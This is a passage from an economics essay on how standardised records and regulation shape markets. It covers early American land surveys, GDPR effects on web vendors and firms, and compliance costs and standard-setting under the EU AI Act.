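However, Georgia's officials got the size of the plots wrong. In one wave of the lottery they chose large plots of 490 acres because the south-east of the area was swamp, then used the same size in the west, where the soil was much better. Bleakley and Ferrie compared farms in the lottery areas with farms in the surrounding counties, where settlers had acquired land in other ways. For 50 to 80 years, average farm size in the lottery areas followed the surveyors' plot size almost one for one. The effect then faded, but took 150 years to disappear.

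Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the wrong plot sizes lowered land values by nearly 20% in 1880, about as much as the grid had added in Ohio. They used farm sizes in the surrounding counties as a guide to what farmers would have chosen freely, and assumed that the loss grows with the square of the gap between those sizes and the plot sizes. The mistake lasted so long partly because, once every plot in an area has an owner, no farm can grow unless another shrinks or disappears, so farmers could not fix the sizes one at a time.

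The federal grid also covered neighbouring Alabama and Florida, but buyers there chose their own land and usually knew something about its quality. The trouble in Georgia seems to have come more from officials deciding in advance how much land a farm needed than from the straight survey lines.

### Hills and earlier owners

A square grid is harder to survey and farm in rough country, where a surveyor has to climb every ridge and a farm may have a ravine through the middle. Libecap and colleagues found that uniform grids were most likely in large regions where a busy land market was expected, and less likely in rugged ones. Ohio is fairly flat, so its 23% is probably close to the most a grid can achieve.

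Some colonies chose a third system for difficult ground. Officials still surveyed the land before anyone settled on it, but they varied the size and shape of the plots to suit the place. The British Colonial Office once instructed its governors in North America to keep plots between 100 and 1,000 acres and let the surveyor decide what best suited each district. This kept most of the benefits of coordination, since plots did not overlap and buyers had a map. One office can therefore run a system without making everything in it the same, but it has to trust the surveyor's judgement, which Georgia was trying to avoid.

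The land already belonged to Native nations. In 1812 Congress authorized a survey of Ohio's northern and western border as soon as "the consent of the Indians can be obtained". By 1818 Native nations had ceded most of the north-west of the state, and surveyors could start preparing it for sale. Georgia took the land for its lotteries mainly from the Creeks and the Cherokee, who were evicted in waves over the first four decades of the nineteenth century. The last evictions led to the Trail of Tears.

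Carlos, Feir and Redish (2021), in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the US Economy*, argue that as settlers' property rights grew stronger, governments increasingly disregarded those of Indigenous nations. The survey contributed to this by speeding up settlement and letting people buy plots without visiting them or learning who had lived there, though settlers also took Native land under metes and bounds. The 23% reflects only the land's value to its new owners, so it omits the earlier owners' losses.

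### Land titles today

Since then, many governments have tried to give poorer landholders the same advantages by mapping their plots and issuing titles. One of the best tests comes from the outskirts of Buenos Aires, where squatters had occupied land and the state tried to buy it for them. Some of the legal owners accepted the price and others went to court, so some families received titles while similar neighbours did not. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2010), in *Property Rights for the Poor*, found that families with titles invested much more in their houses and that their children got more schooling. Easier borrowing did not explain the gains. The results support the view that secure records help people with little property, but they weaken the argument about lenders, who may care more about a borrower's income than about a clear title to a cheap house.

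Benito Arruñada, an economist at Pompeu Fabra University, is more sceptical about programmes that make every owner mark out a plot. In *Evolving Practice in Land Demarcation*, he observes that most titling projects have for decades tried to cover all land, often by making participation compulsory. In the areas he examined, lawsuits over land seem to have increased after governments made physical demarcation mandatory. That is the opposite of the Ohio result, and timing may explain the difference. Federal surveyors drew their lines before the settlers arrived, whereas modern titling programmes draw them through places where families have lived for generations, often with vague boundaries that nobody had reason to dispute. Some of the lawsuits may settle old disagreements for good, so the increase does not prove that the programmes did harm.

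Arruñada also used World Bank data to examine whether merging the agency that maps land with the one that registers titles helps. The Bank's *Doing Business 2018* report recommended bringing all the agencies involved in a property transfer under one roof, which is centralization in the sense of fewer regulators. Countries that had linked or merged the two agencies did not have lower transaction costs. This is only a correlation between countries, but it suggests that people can have the benefits of a common standard without a single office running it.

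### A plot of land and an AI system

A quarter section's description from 1800 is still correct because the land hasn't moved. An AI system's behaviour is much harder to describe, because AI agents often get different results on the same task from one run to the next. The description also goes out of date, since the developer may update the system every few weeks.

The description that identified a plot was also very short, since it needed only the location and size. Surveyors also noted streams and land quality, but buyers could tell plots apart without those notes. The closest equivalent in AI is a record of which version of a model a product contains and who is responsible for it. Hadfield's proposed registry would hold roughly this information for frontier models. Ohio is good evidence for a standard of this kind, but weaker evidence for rules on how a system must be tested or what it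 may do. To write those rules, lawmakers have to guess in advance what will suit very different users, much as Georgia's officials had to guess the right size for a farm.

The government also paid for the survey before it sold the land, so settlers did not have to hire someone to lay out a township. AI laws usually make developers pay for documentation, so a small firm has to cover that fixed cost before it becomes easier for strangers to trust. If a public laboratory ran the standard tests and published the results at no charge, small AI firms would be in much the same position as the settlers.

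## The GDPR and the market for web technology

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires firms that handle the personal data of people in the European Union to write and defend their own descriptions of how they handle it. Settlers in Ohio, by contrast, could use a description of their land that the government had paid for. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including a phone's internet address, so the law reaches more than 20 million firms. It prescribes few exact methods, so each firm decides what protection is appropriate and must be ready to justify its decision to an inspector.

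Economists have measured the effects of the GDPR better than those of any other broad duty to document and justify the use of data. Enforcement began on a single day, so they can compare the weeks before and after it. Outsiders can also observe part of what firms do, because anyone who visits a web page can see which other companies it makes their browser contact. But the GDPR both makes firms more legible to regulators and discourages them from collecting data about people, and most of the measured effects combine the two.

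### What a website has to answer for

Under the GDPR a firm has to:

- keep a record of how it processes personal data
- have a legal basis for each use, one of six that the law accepts
- assess the risks of some kinds of processing in advance
- name a data protection officer in certain cases
- secure the data and report breaches
- answer people who ask to see, correct, transfer or delete their data

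Websites carry a further burden because they usually rely on outside companies, called vendors. A news site hires vendors to sell its advertising space, host its videos, count its visitors and add buttons for sharing articles. When somebody opens the page, their browser contacts each vendor and gives it at least an internet address. About half of the vendors also place a cookie, a small file that lets them recognize the same browser later. European regulators hold that the site needs the visitor's consent for this. The visitor must opt in, and the consent notice must name every purpose and every outside company that processes the data.

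The site's owner can therefore be fined over the vendors it uses, by up to 4% of annual worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is more. In July 2021 the French regulator fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 over cookies. An owner worried about fines can drop some vendors, and must then choose which to keep. A hospital that must answer for the AI it buys is in a similar position, so site owners' choices help test whether buyers who carry legal risk turn to large, familiar suppliers.

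### Scanning 27,000 homepages

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, listed the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Removing overlaps left about 28,000 sites, of which they could scan 27,303. A program opened each homepage in a browser that appeared to be in France and recorded every vendor the page contacted. It clicked on nothing, so it never gave consent. They ran it once just before the GDPR's enforcement deadline and 13 times afterwards, up to early December 2018.

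A week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down 15% from 14.5. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which suggests that most site owners had waited until the last moment. Advertising vendors lost the most, 24%. The only category that grew was vendors that help sites comply with privacy law.

Johnson and colleagues then asked whether small vendors lost more than large ones. They used the HHI, the sum of the squared market shares, and defined a vendor's market share as its share of all the links between sites and vendors. Suppose that ten websites use three advertising vendors. Vendor A works for all ten, and B and C work for five each. That makes 20 links, with shares of 50%, 25% and 25%:

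HHI = 50² + 25² + 25² = 3,750

Now a privacy law arrives. A loses one site, and B and C lose two each. The 15 links that remain give shares of 60%, 20% and 20%:

HHI = 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400

The index has risen by 17%, although A has lost customers. If every vendor had lost a fifth of its sites, the index would have stayed at 3,750, because it depends only on the vendors' market shares.

The index also rose by 17% across all the real vendors, from 146 to 171. The table includes Johnson and colleagues' figures for the four largest categories.

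| Market | HHI before | HHI one week after | Change after one week | Change by December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

American competition authorities at the time considered a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index was above 2,500, and they closely examined mergers that would raise the index by more than about 100 points. Audience measurement and social media were already far above 2,500, and each rose by more than 100 points in a week.

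### Google's share

An overall index of 146 is what a market of about 68 equal vendors would have. The figure is this low despite Google's size because it counts Google Analytics, Google's advertising platform and Google's other products as separate vendors. Together they held 28.8% of all links before the deadline and 31.9% a week later. Counted as a single firm, Google alone would add 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after it. Measured by ownership, the market was therefore far more concentrated than in the overall index, and concentration rose by several times as many points.

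Google and Facebook still lost customers. Google Analytics fell from 78.3% of sites before the deadline to 72.0% a week later, and Facebook fell from 49.8% to 45.0%, but other vendors lost more. When a site that had used Google's advertising platform alongside a rival dropped one of the two, it dropped the rival 98.9% of the time. When Johnson and colleagues left Google and Facebook out of the calculation, the concentration index for the remaining vendors fell by 6%. The whole rise in concentration therefore came from those two companies, with no general shift from small vendors to large ones. In native advertising, a small category of adverts made to look like articles, sites kept the leading firm in only about a fifth of 23 such cases.

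The obvious objection is that Google was already dominant before the GDPR. A website owner who cuts vendors will usually keep the one that brings in the most money, whatever the reason for cutting. Google might have beaten rival vendors as often if owners had been trying to make their pages load faster. The GDPR gave thousands of owners a reason to cut vendors in the same week, but it did not create Google's advantage.

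### Six months later

By December 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before the deadline, and overall concentration was back at its old level. Advertising, the category that regulators had criticized most, was the only exception, with 6% fewer vendors per site and a concentration index 6% higher. By the end of the year, site owners had restored only a third of the links they broke in May, and most of the growth came from links to vendors they had not used before.

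Weak enforcement probably explains part of the recovery. Regulators published reports criticizing the industry but imposed no precedent-setting fines until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies. In a survey, 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. Johnson and colleagues suggest that website owners felt less pressure as the months passed, though they could not observe what owners expected. Consent pop-ups account for only about 1% of the recovery. Ordinary growth in vendor use, which had been about 6% a year, might account for a fifth.

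The study had no proper comparison group either, because American sites with European visitors also have to obey the GDPR, and some sites changed their pages for everybody. It therefore compares the same sites before and after one date. This works well over a week, when little else has time to change, but much less well over six months, which limits what the study can show about lasting centralization. But sites cut vendors and concentration rose again in autumn 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a stricter version of its common consent standard, and in spring 2021, when the French regulator set a deadline for obeying its cookie rules. How long such a rise would last under steady enforcement is still unknown.

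*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson 2023), a review of the field, lists the missing comparison group as a general difficulty, along with uneven compliance and the law's effect on the data that researchers can see. Goldberg, one of Johnson's co-authors on the website study, explains the last of these. A shop's records may show fewer visitors after the law because fewer people came or because the shop stopped recording some of them. The scans of homepages mostly avoid this problem because they do not depend on the sites' own records. A site that waited for consent before contacting vendors would have appeared to use none, but sites with consent tools were no more likely than before to load without any vendors.

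### Apps that never appeared

A study of mobile apps points to much larger effects, though the evidence that the GDPR caused them is weaker. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and about a third fewer a year later. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

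The researchers found new apps through the store's own suggestions, often several months after launch, so the latest quarters always seemed to have fewer new apps than they did. To correct for this in the second figure, they compared only apps found within the same length of time after launch.

The new apps that were never released matter more than the existing apps that were removed. A developer whose app is already in the store knows whether anyone uses it and will remove it if it isn't worth the trouble of complying, but nobody knows whether people will use an app that doesn't exist yet. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as fast as the total number of new apps, so the drop included apps that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run users would lose about a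 third of the benefit they get from apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, object that the study has no control condition and omits a key variable, so it probably overestimates the number of apps that left because of the GDPR. They think other changes in the Play Store explain the departures better. Janßen and colleagues can partly answer this objection for new apps, because the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's policies do not apply. Their Apple data do not cover departures, so they cannot answer the objection there.

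The timing is also ambiguous. New apps began to decline in the second half of 2017, months before the deadline. Developers who knew the law was coming may have given up early, as Janßen and colleagues argue, but the numbers would have looked much the same if a boom had been ending anyway. In their October 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven reported having removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law did stop some apps, then, but these shares are well below the estimated losses of a third of existing apps and half of new ones. The comparison is imperfect, because the survey counted developers rather than apps and missed those who had left the business.

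None of this measures concentration directly, since one developer may own dozens of apps. But use per app rose among apps launched after the law, as the fixed-cost formula predicts when each product needs more customers to cover its costs.

### The cost of data and the size of the firm

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has a better comparison group. It uses the billing records of a large cloud provider, which rents out storage and computing power over the internet, to compare about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with as many that used only American ones. The two groups' use had moved in parallel before the GDPR. Two years after it, the European firms' data storage had fallen 26% relative to that of comparable American firms, and their computing had fallen 15%. Firms that had also been using another cloud provider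 do not account for the result.

To turn this into a cost, Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily firms replace data with computing when data becomes more expensive. The answer was hardly at all, because the two work together. They then worked out what rise in the price of data would have led firms to change their mix as they did, and arrived at 22% on average and 28% for software firms. For a software firm, the rest goes in steps:

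1. Data is the smaller part of what the firm spends on data and computing together, so that combined cost rises by about 5.3%.
2. Data and computing make up about 11.8% of all its production costs.
3. Its production costs therefore rise by about 0.6% (5.3% of 11.8%).

The same steps give about 0.2% for other service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers.

The cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms by number of employees and by 14% for the largest fifth. Trebbi and Zhang found the opposite pattern for American regulation in general, where the smallest firms spend the smallest share of their wage bill on compliance. One possible reason for the difference is that the GDPR has few exemptions for small firms. By the arithmetic above, however, the gap of 15 percentage points comes to about a third of one per cent of a software firm's production costs, which would put few firms out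 of business by itself.

Demirer and colleagues measured only the costs that grow with the amount of data. They left out fixed costs, such as a data protection officer's salary, because these do not change how much data a firm stores. They also studied only firms that had been steady customers before the law, so their figures exclude businesses that never started because of it. They cite surveys that put the total cost of compliance between $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for the largest. If both numbers are right, a large firm with more than about 41 times the sales of a small one pays less per euro of sales. The surveys are rough, and one comes from Accenture, a consultancy.

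Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding companies in 31 countries outside the EU from 2011 to 2020. The GDPR also binds foreign firms that target European consumers, so they measured how much of each industry's sales to consumers went to the EU and tested whether the more exposed firms did worse from 2018 on. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1% while their sales held steady, which suggests that their costs rose, not that they lost customers. Their exceptional expenses rose but their ordinary operating costs did not, and the effect on profits faded after about a year.

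The main burden fell on smaller companies. As an indication of the work involved, VoxEU notes that Facebook reportedly hired about 1,000 engineers, managers and lawyers in response to the law. But the company database over-represents large, old and productive firms, and Frey and Presidente excluded EU companies to keep other European economic shocks from affecting the results. Small European firms, which critics of the GDPR worry about most, are therefore missing. The estimate has also changed, as Frey and Presidente's earlier account, *The GDPR effect*, put the average fall in profits across all industries at 8%. They do not insist that the GDPR caused even the later, smaller fall.

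Still, a one-time cost largely fits the fixed-cost argument, because an established firm recovers from it within a year or so, while every new firm has to pay it before selling anything.

### Fixed costs or trusted suppliers

Johnson and Shriver's *Data minimization & concentration* sets out three ways in which the GDPR could have concentrated the market for web technology. Visitors might consent more readily to companies they have heard of. Large vendors might be able to spread the cost of compliance over more customers. Or site owners might prefer large vendors for their products or their compliance.

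The website study gives little support to the first explanation. The index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a consent tool and among sites that did not. A survey of 1,000 popular European sites in August 2018 found none that listed its vendors on the first screen of the pop-up, so most visitors never saw the names.

If fixed costs had driven the rise, small vendors should have left the European market, but few did. The largest vendor to disappear completely from sites with mainly European visitors had been on only 101 of them, and new vendors made up for those that left. Fixed costs may have done more harm later, since they can take more than a few months to close a business. But the rise in May 2018 came from customers' decisions, so it is the best available evidence for the trusted-supplier channel.

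Fear of fines clearly affected those decisions. A site with few European visitors earns little from them but risks a fine based on its worldwide revenue, and such sites cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. It is less clear whether this fear also made owners choose Google. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably handled personal data and by only 6% among the others. That could be because owners wanted a safe supplier, or because they cut more vendors where the law applied and kept the most useful ones.

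In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so website owners who kept them took on extra compliance work. This is evidence against the idea that owners chose Google because it made compliance easier. However, Google had brought several other advertising vendors under its own contracts, which let a site deal with one company instead of many. The evidence supports the view that owners under legal pressure kept the supplier they could least do without, but it does not establish that they thought a big company's compliance was better. In a market without a dominant supplier, the same pressure might have spread losses more evenly among suppliers.

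### One law, thirty regulators

The GDPR made the rules more uniform without reducing the number of regulators. It replaced a directive that each country had implemented differently, but national authorities still enforce it. When a case crosses borders, the authority in the country of the firm's main establishment takes the lead. For Google and Facebook that is Ireland, but the French regulator still fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million in January 2022. Demirer and colleagues found that firms cut their stored data somewhat more where they thought their national regulator was strict, though the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

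Fines on the largest companies came slowly but eventually became large. Demirer and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines worth more than €3 billion in total. Amazon's €746 million fine and Meta's May 2023 fine of €1.2 billion make up about €1.9 billion of that. A quarter of the fines were under €2,000 and fell on small businesses.

Websites' practices became more uniform on the surface, as the share with a ready-made consent or cookie notice rose from 9.5% to 17.1% during 2018. The market for these compliance services also seems to have become much more concentrated. Its concentration index rose from 3,825 to 5,985, but that figure is doubtful because Johnson and colleagues used a pre-GDPR list of vendors, which left out newcomers.

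Many sites displayed notices but otherwise carried on as before. Most of those that asked for consent let visitors accept by clicking "OK" but made refusing take more steps, although the law requires people to opt in. Many also contacted their vendors before the visitor clicked anything. The Dutch and Irish regulators explained that this broke the rules, but it was still widespread in 2019.

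## The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems

The GDPR lets each firm choose how to protect personal data and then makes it defend the choice. The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, the strictest short of a ban, apply to far fewer firms than the GDPR does, but they specify much more of what those firms must write down. The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure, except those that pose no significant risk of harm. The second is AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

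Companies were due to start meeting these duties on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days earlier, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for the products. Economists therefore have no before-and-after data like those on the GDPR, and every estimate of the duties' cost is a forecast.

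### What a provider must produce and who checks it

A provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The ten-person firm with the applicant-ranking program is one, and its program is high-risk because it screens people for jobs. To sell it in the EU, the firm will have to:

- run a risk management process, including tests of the system
- check the quality of the training data and look for bias in them
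- write technical documentation
- build in automatic logging, so that others can trace what the system did
- give employers instructions for using it
- design it so that a person can oversee it and step in
- show that it is accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- set up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for how the firm designs, tests and corrects its products
- carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the requirements, and register the system in an EU database
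- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents

The firm itself does the conformity assessment for most high-risk systems, which Corporate Europe Observatory describes as an important win for industry lobbyists. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an assessment by a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national government. The applicant-ranking program doesn't, so no outsider has to read its file before the first sale. Once a system is on sale, national authorities can ask for the file and act against the provider, but they may never ask. Employers who use the system must assign its oversight to people with the right training.

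### Forecasts from €10,000 to €300,000

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that a company already following standard business procedures would pay at most about €10,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify some systems. In the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the Commission's staff wrote that no reliable calculations existed because most of the Act did not yet apply, and that costs would rise significantly if firms had to comply without official technical standards.

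The estimate of how much costs would rise without standards comes from a survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, which received 44 responses. Of those who answered the question, a fifth expected costs to be at least 80% higher, 13% expected a rise of 50 to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20 to 50%. The other 40% gave no figure. The European Commission uses an average of 34%, the figure one gets by counting those 40% as expecting no rise. Leaving them out gives about 57%. Even at 57%, a cost of €10,000 would rise to less than €16,000. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Niestadt (2026), reports that the Commission has admitted several of its first estimates could be too low.

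The study that the Commission ordered for its first estimate, carried out by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies, gave much larger figures. According to CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), a firm without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

Companies expect similar costs. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 organizations with between five and 4,000 employees, including the French model developer Mistral and the German defence company Helsing. Some providers expected to pay about €100,000 a year for compliance staff and to spend 10 to 20% of the founders' or managers' time on standards. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies expected to pay €200,000 to €300,000 a year. Kilian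 heads a company that tests AI systems and sits on the board of the German AI Association, which wants lighter rules. The companies also had a reason to give high figures, since lawmakers might read them.

Where a firm's cost falls between €10,000 and €300,000 depends mostly on how much compliance work it already does. A maker of medical devices has kept files for inspectors for years and can add to them. Kilian and colleagues found that such companies were fairly confident, while education companies, which had never had to work with technical standards, found them hard even to interpret. A new firm in a previously unregulated field is therefore the most likely to pay the high figure and the least like the company in the Commission's estimate.

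### The quarrel over 17%

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, wrote that the Act would add 17% to all spending on AI and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The estimate made headlines. The 17% came from the CEPS study, and CEPS replied that the Center had misused the figure.

The study's 17% figure was the compliance cost of a high-risk system at a firm that did not yet meet any of the requirements. The Center apparently multiplied it by all the money Europeans might invest in AI. CEPS assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, which alone cuts €30 billion to €3 billion. Many firms test their systems for accuracy anyway, so the true extra cost would be lower still. CEPS conceded that others might reasonably dispute the 10%. Kilian and colleagues cite a classification of 106 AI systems that found at least 18% to be high-risk, and a survey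 of 113 AI companies in which the share was 33%. Those shares would give costs of about €5 billion and €10 billion.

CEPS was right about the error, but none of these totals shows whether the Act favours large firms. A cost equal to 17% of a firm's investment is proportionally the same for every firm, so in the fixed-cost formula it raises c, the cost of each unit, but not F. The quality management system belongs in F, because a firm needs only one however much it sells. The two think tanks hardly disagreed about this cost. The Center had warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000, a figure it probably reached by adding CEPS's €330,000 and €71,400. CEPS replied that only a firm with no existing system would pay the full amount, but agreed that the costs were relevant for small firms.

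### Two firms with the same file

Suppose two firms sell the applicant-ranking program at the price and cost used earlier, €500 a licence and €300 to provide it. One has revenue of €1 million a year and so sells 2,000 licences, and the other has revenue of €100 million and sells 200,000. The table shows what compliance adds to the cost of a licence (F/q) and how many licences a firm must sell to break even (F/(p − c)). The Commission's €10,000 is counted as a yearly cost, and CEPS's set-up cost is spread over five years.

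| Forecast | F per year | Added cost per licence, €1 million firm | Added cost per licence, €100 million firm | Licences needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | €10,000 | €5 | €0.05 | 50 |
| CEPS, firm with no quality management system | €110,000–137,400 | €55–69 | €0.55–0.69 | 550–687 |
| Companies interviewed by Kilian and colleagues | €100,000–300,000 | €50–150 | €0.50–1.50 | 500–1,500 |

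If the Commission is right, the small firm would spend 1% of its revenue on compliance, and the rules would do little to concentrate the market. If the highest forecast is right, it would spend 30%. That would cut what it has left each year after the cost of providing its licences from €400,000 to €100,000, and it has to pay the engineers who develop the program out of that money. The large firm would spend at most 0.3% of its revenue under any of the forecasts.

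The actual gap is probably narrower. A firm with €100 million in revenue is likely to sell several systems, each with its own file, so its F is larger. The small firm, if it has fewer than ten employees, may use a simplified quality management system, which the Act allowed from the start. But nobody has measured how much this saves, and the large firm is more likely to have a full quality management system already.

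Compliance could also bring customers. Established health and legal technology companies told Kilian and colleagues that the rules might strengthen clients' trust, while younger companies mostly saw them as a barrier.

### Who writes the standards

The Act requires providers to reduce risks to an acceptable level but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. The EU leaves such details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following the standards is voluntary, but authorities presume that a provider who does so is obeying the law, and in certain cases the provider can then assess its own system and save the cost of an outside assessor. For a small firm, a clear standard could replace an expensive legal opinion, much as the survey grid saved distant buyers of Ohio land from investigating each plot.

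The standards are late. The Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the responsible committee, JTC 21, missed its extended deadline of August 2025. By that October it had published only 15 of 45 planned standards, according to *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025), an article by the head of a lobby group for small digital firms. Firms told Kilian and colleagues that it takes about a year to comply with a single standard. They might also have had to buy the standards, at €100 to €300 each, to find out which ones applied. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and must be free to read. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which sell many of the texts that European standards build on, then sued the Commission to protect their copyright.

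Most of the JTC 21 members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified came from companies and consultancies. Only 9% came from civil society groups and 16% from universities and think tanks. The committee does not publish a list of members, so the group found most of the names on LinkedIn. The Commission counts more than 200 experts and the committee itself more than 300, so the sample may miss half of them. More than half of the company representatives were from European firms, which weakens the case that American companies have taken over the committee. But most of those European firms had one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

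The voting rules may matter more than the number of seats. National delegations vote on the draft standards, and a company with offices in several countries can join several national standards bodies. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about hearing people from seven countries voice similar opinions, then learning that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three of the delegations. Trade unions and consumer groups receive EU money to take part but cannot vote.

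A dispute over an AI management standard is a good test of whether this influence decides what the standards contain. Large American companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited. That standard deals with risk to the organization, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The committee decided to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, so the companies did not get everything they wanted. But the dispute delayed work on the quality management standard by more than a year. Of all the standards, this one would help small firms most with their largest fixed cost, and the delay does less harm to companies with their own lawyers.

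Gornet's (2025) doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, draws on interviews with JTC 21's experts. Those from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society struggle to find the time and money to take part and are often frustrated. Gornet also found that the committee avoids hard choices about values by keeping its texts general. Its main standard on trustworthy AI may largely repeat the law it is supposed to explain, in which case a small firm would still need a lawyer. Gornet proposes separate standards for particular uses, which could be more precise.

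The companies Kilian and colleagues interviewed had mostly stayed away from the committee. Smaller ones said they took part rarely or irregularly because they lacked staff and knowledge, and some called the discussions one-sided. Yet the standards will probably affect companies well beyond those with high-risk systems. Some companies whose products fall outside the rules plan to follow them anyway, because their customers may have to comply or because it seems safer. Defence companies, which the Act exempts, are also monitoring the standards. Practice could therefore become more uniform even among firms the rules don't cover.

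Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025 with the letter *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produce or how. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with recent court rulings. JTC 21, the committee that decides what AI companies must disclose, keeps its membership and minutes confidential. Anjinho asked how many of its members represent industry and gave the Commission until 15 January 2026 to reply.

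### The Digital Omnibus and mid-sized firms

The postponement was part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect on 27 July 2026. ACT, a trade group that had called the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies, said in *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) that the changes addressed several of its members' concerns but left gaps.

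Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 employees, already had some concessions under the Act, such as simplified technical documentation. CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union* reports that the Omnibus extends several of these to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown SME status but have fewer than 750 employees. The firm with €100 million in revenue could well be one of them. The German AI Association (2026) had pressed for the change, citing a "cliff effect" in which a start-up could pass the SME limit with one funding round or a few months of hiring, then face the full duties before it had the staff to handle them.

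The Commission's figures suggest that the cliff is very small. Its staff assumed that lighter duties would save a mid-cap about €2,000 a year, a quarter of the roughly €8,000 it spends on documentation and information for users. No company would stop hiring to save that much. If the cliff is as large as the industry says, the Commission's cost estimates must be far too low.

The European Commission expected the following yearly savings for businesses from its proposal:

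| Change | Saving per year | How the Commission worked it out |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies × €1,000 |
| High-risk duties wait for standards | €68–204 million | 34% of €200–600 million |
| Lighter duties for small mid-caps | €2.5 million | 1,250 companies × €2,000 |
| Providers need not register systems they judge not to be high-risk | €0.15 million | 1,485 companies × €100 |

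Niestadt reports total savings of as much as €429.5 million, with about 0.6% coming from the lighter duties for mid-caps. More than half would come from dropping a duty that applied to companies of every size, whatever the risk of their systems. Most of the rest comes from a delay, which helps every provider but also gives those already on the market more time to sell without the file.

Even the €2.5 million saving looks too high. The Commission's staff started from 38,000 small mid-caps in the EU and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers have high-risk systems. Multiplying these figures gives about 520 companies, not 1,250, and a saving of about €1 million.

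However, the proposal also offered all SMEs the simplified quality management system that only the smallest firms could use before. The comparison leaves out this concession, which may be worth more. The European Commission estimated that it would reach about 7,000 more companies but did not estimate its value. If each saved a quarter of the €71,400 that CEPS allows for yearly upkeep, the total would be about €125 million a year.

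Lawmakers changed some of the proposal before passing it. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the duty on staff knowledge in the final law as softened, so the largest saving may be smaller than forecast. The final law also takes AI in machinery out of the direct reach of the high-risk rules, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). This moves one industry away from a single set of rules.

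### More work for the AI Office

The Act leaves most enforcement to national authorities, but many governments were slow to name them. Only eight of the 27 member states had clearly done so by autumn 2025, according to Toffaletti. Many governments said they lacked money and experts and asked for the AI Office, part of the Commission in Brussels, to do more of the work.

The Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both the model and the system. Its staff counted at least 230 AI systems built on such models and up to 100 more inside platforms. They estimated that national authorities could do without 117 full-time staff, that the AI Office would need 55, and that the public would save €3.7 million a year. The final law lets the Office carry out on-site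 inspections and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

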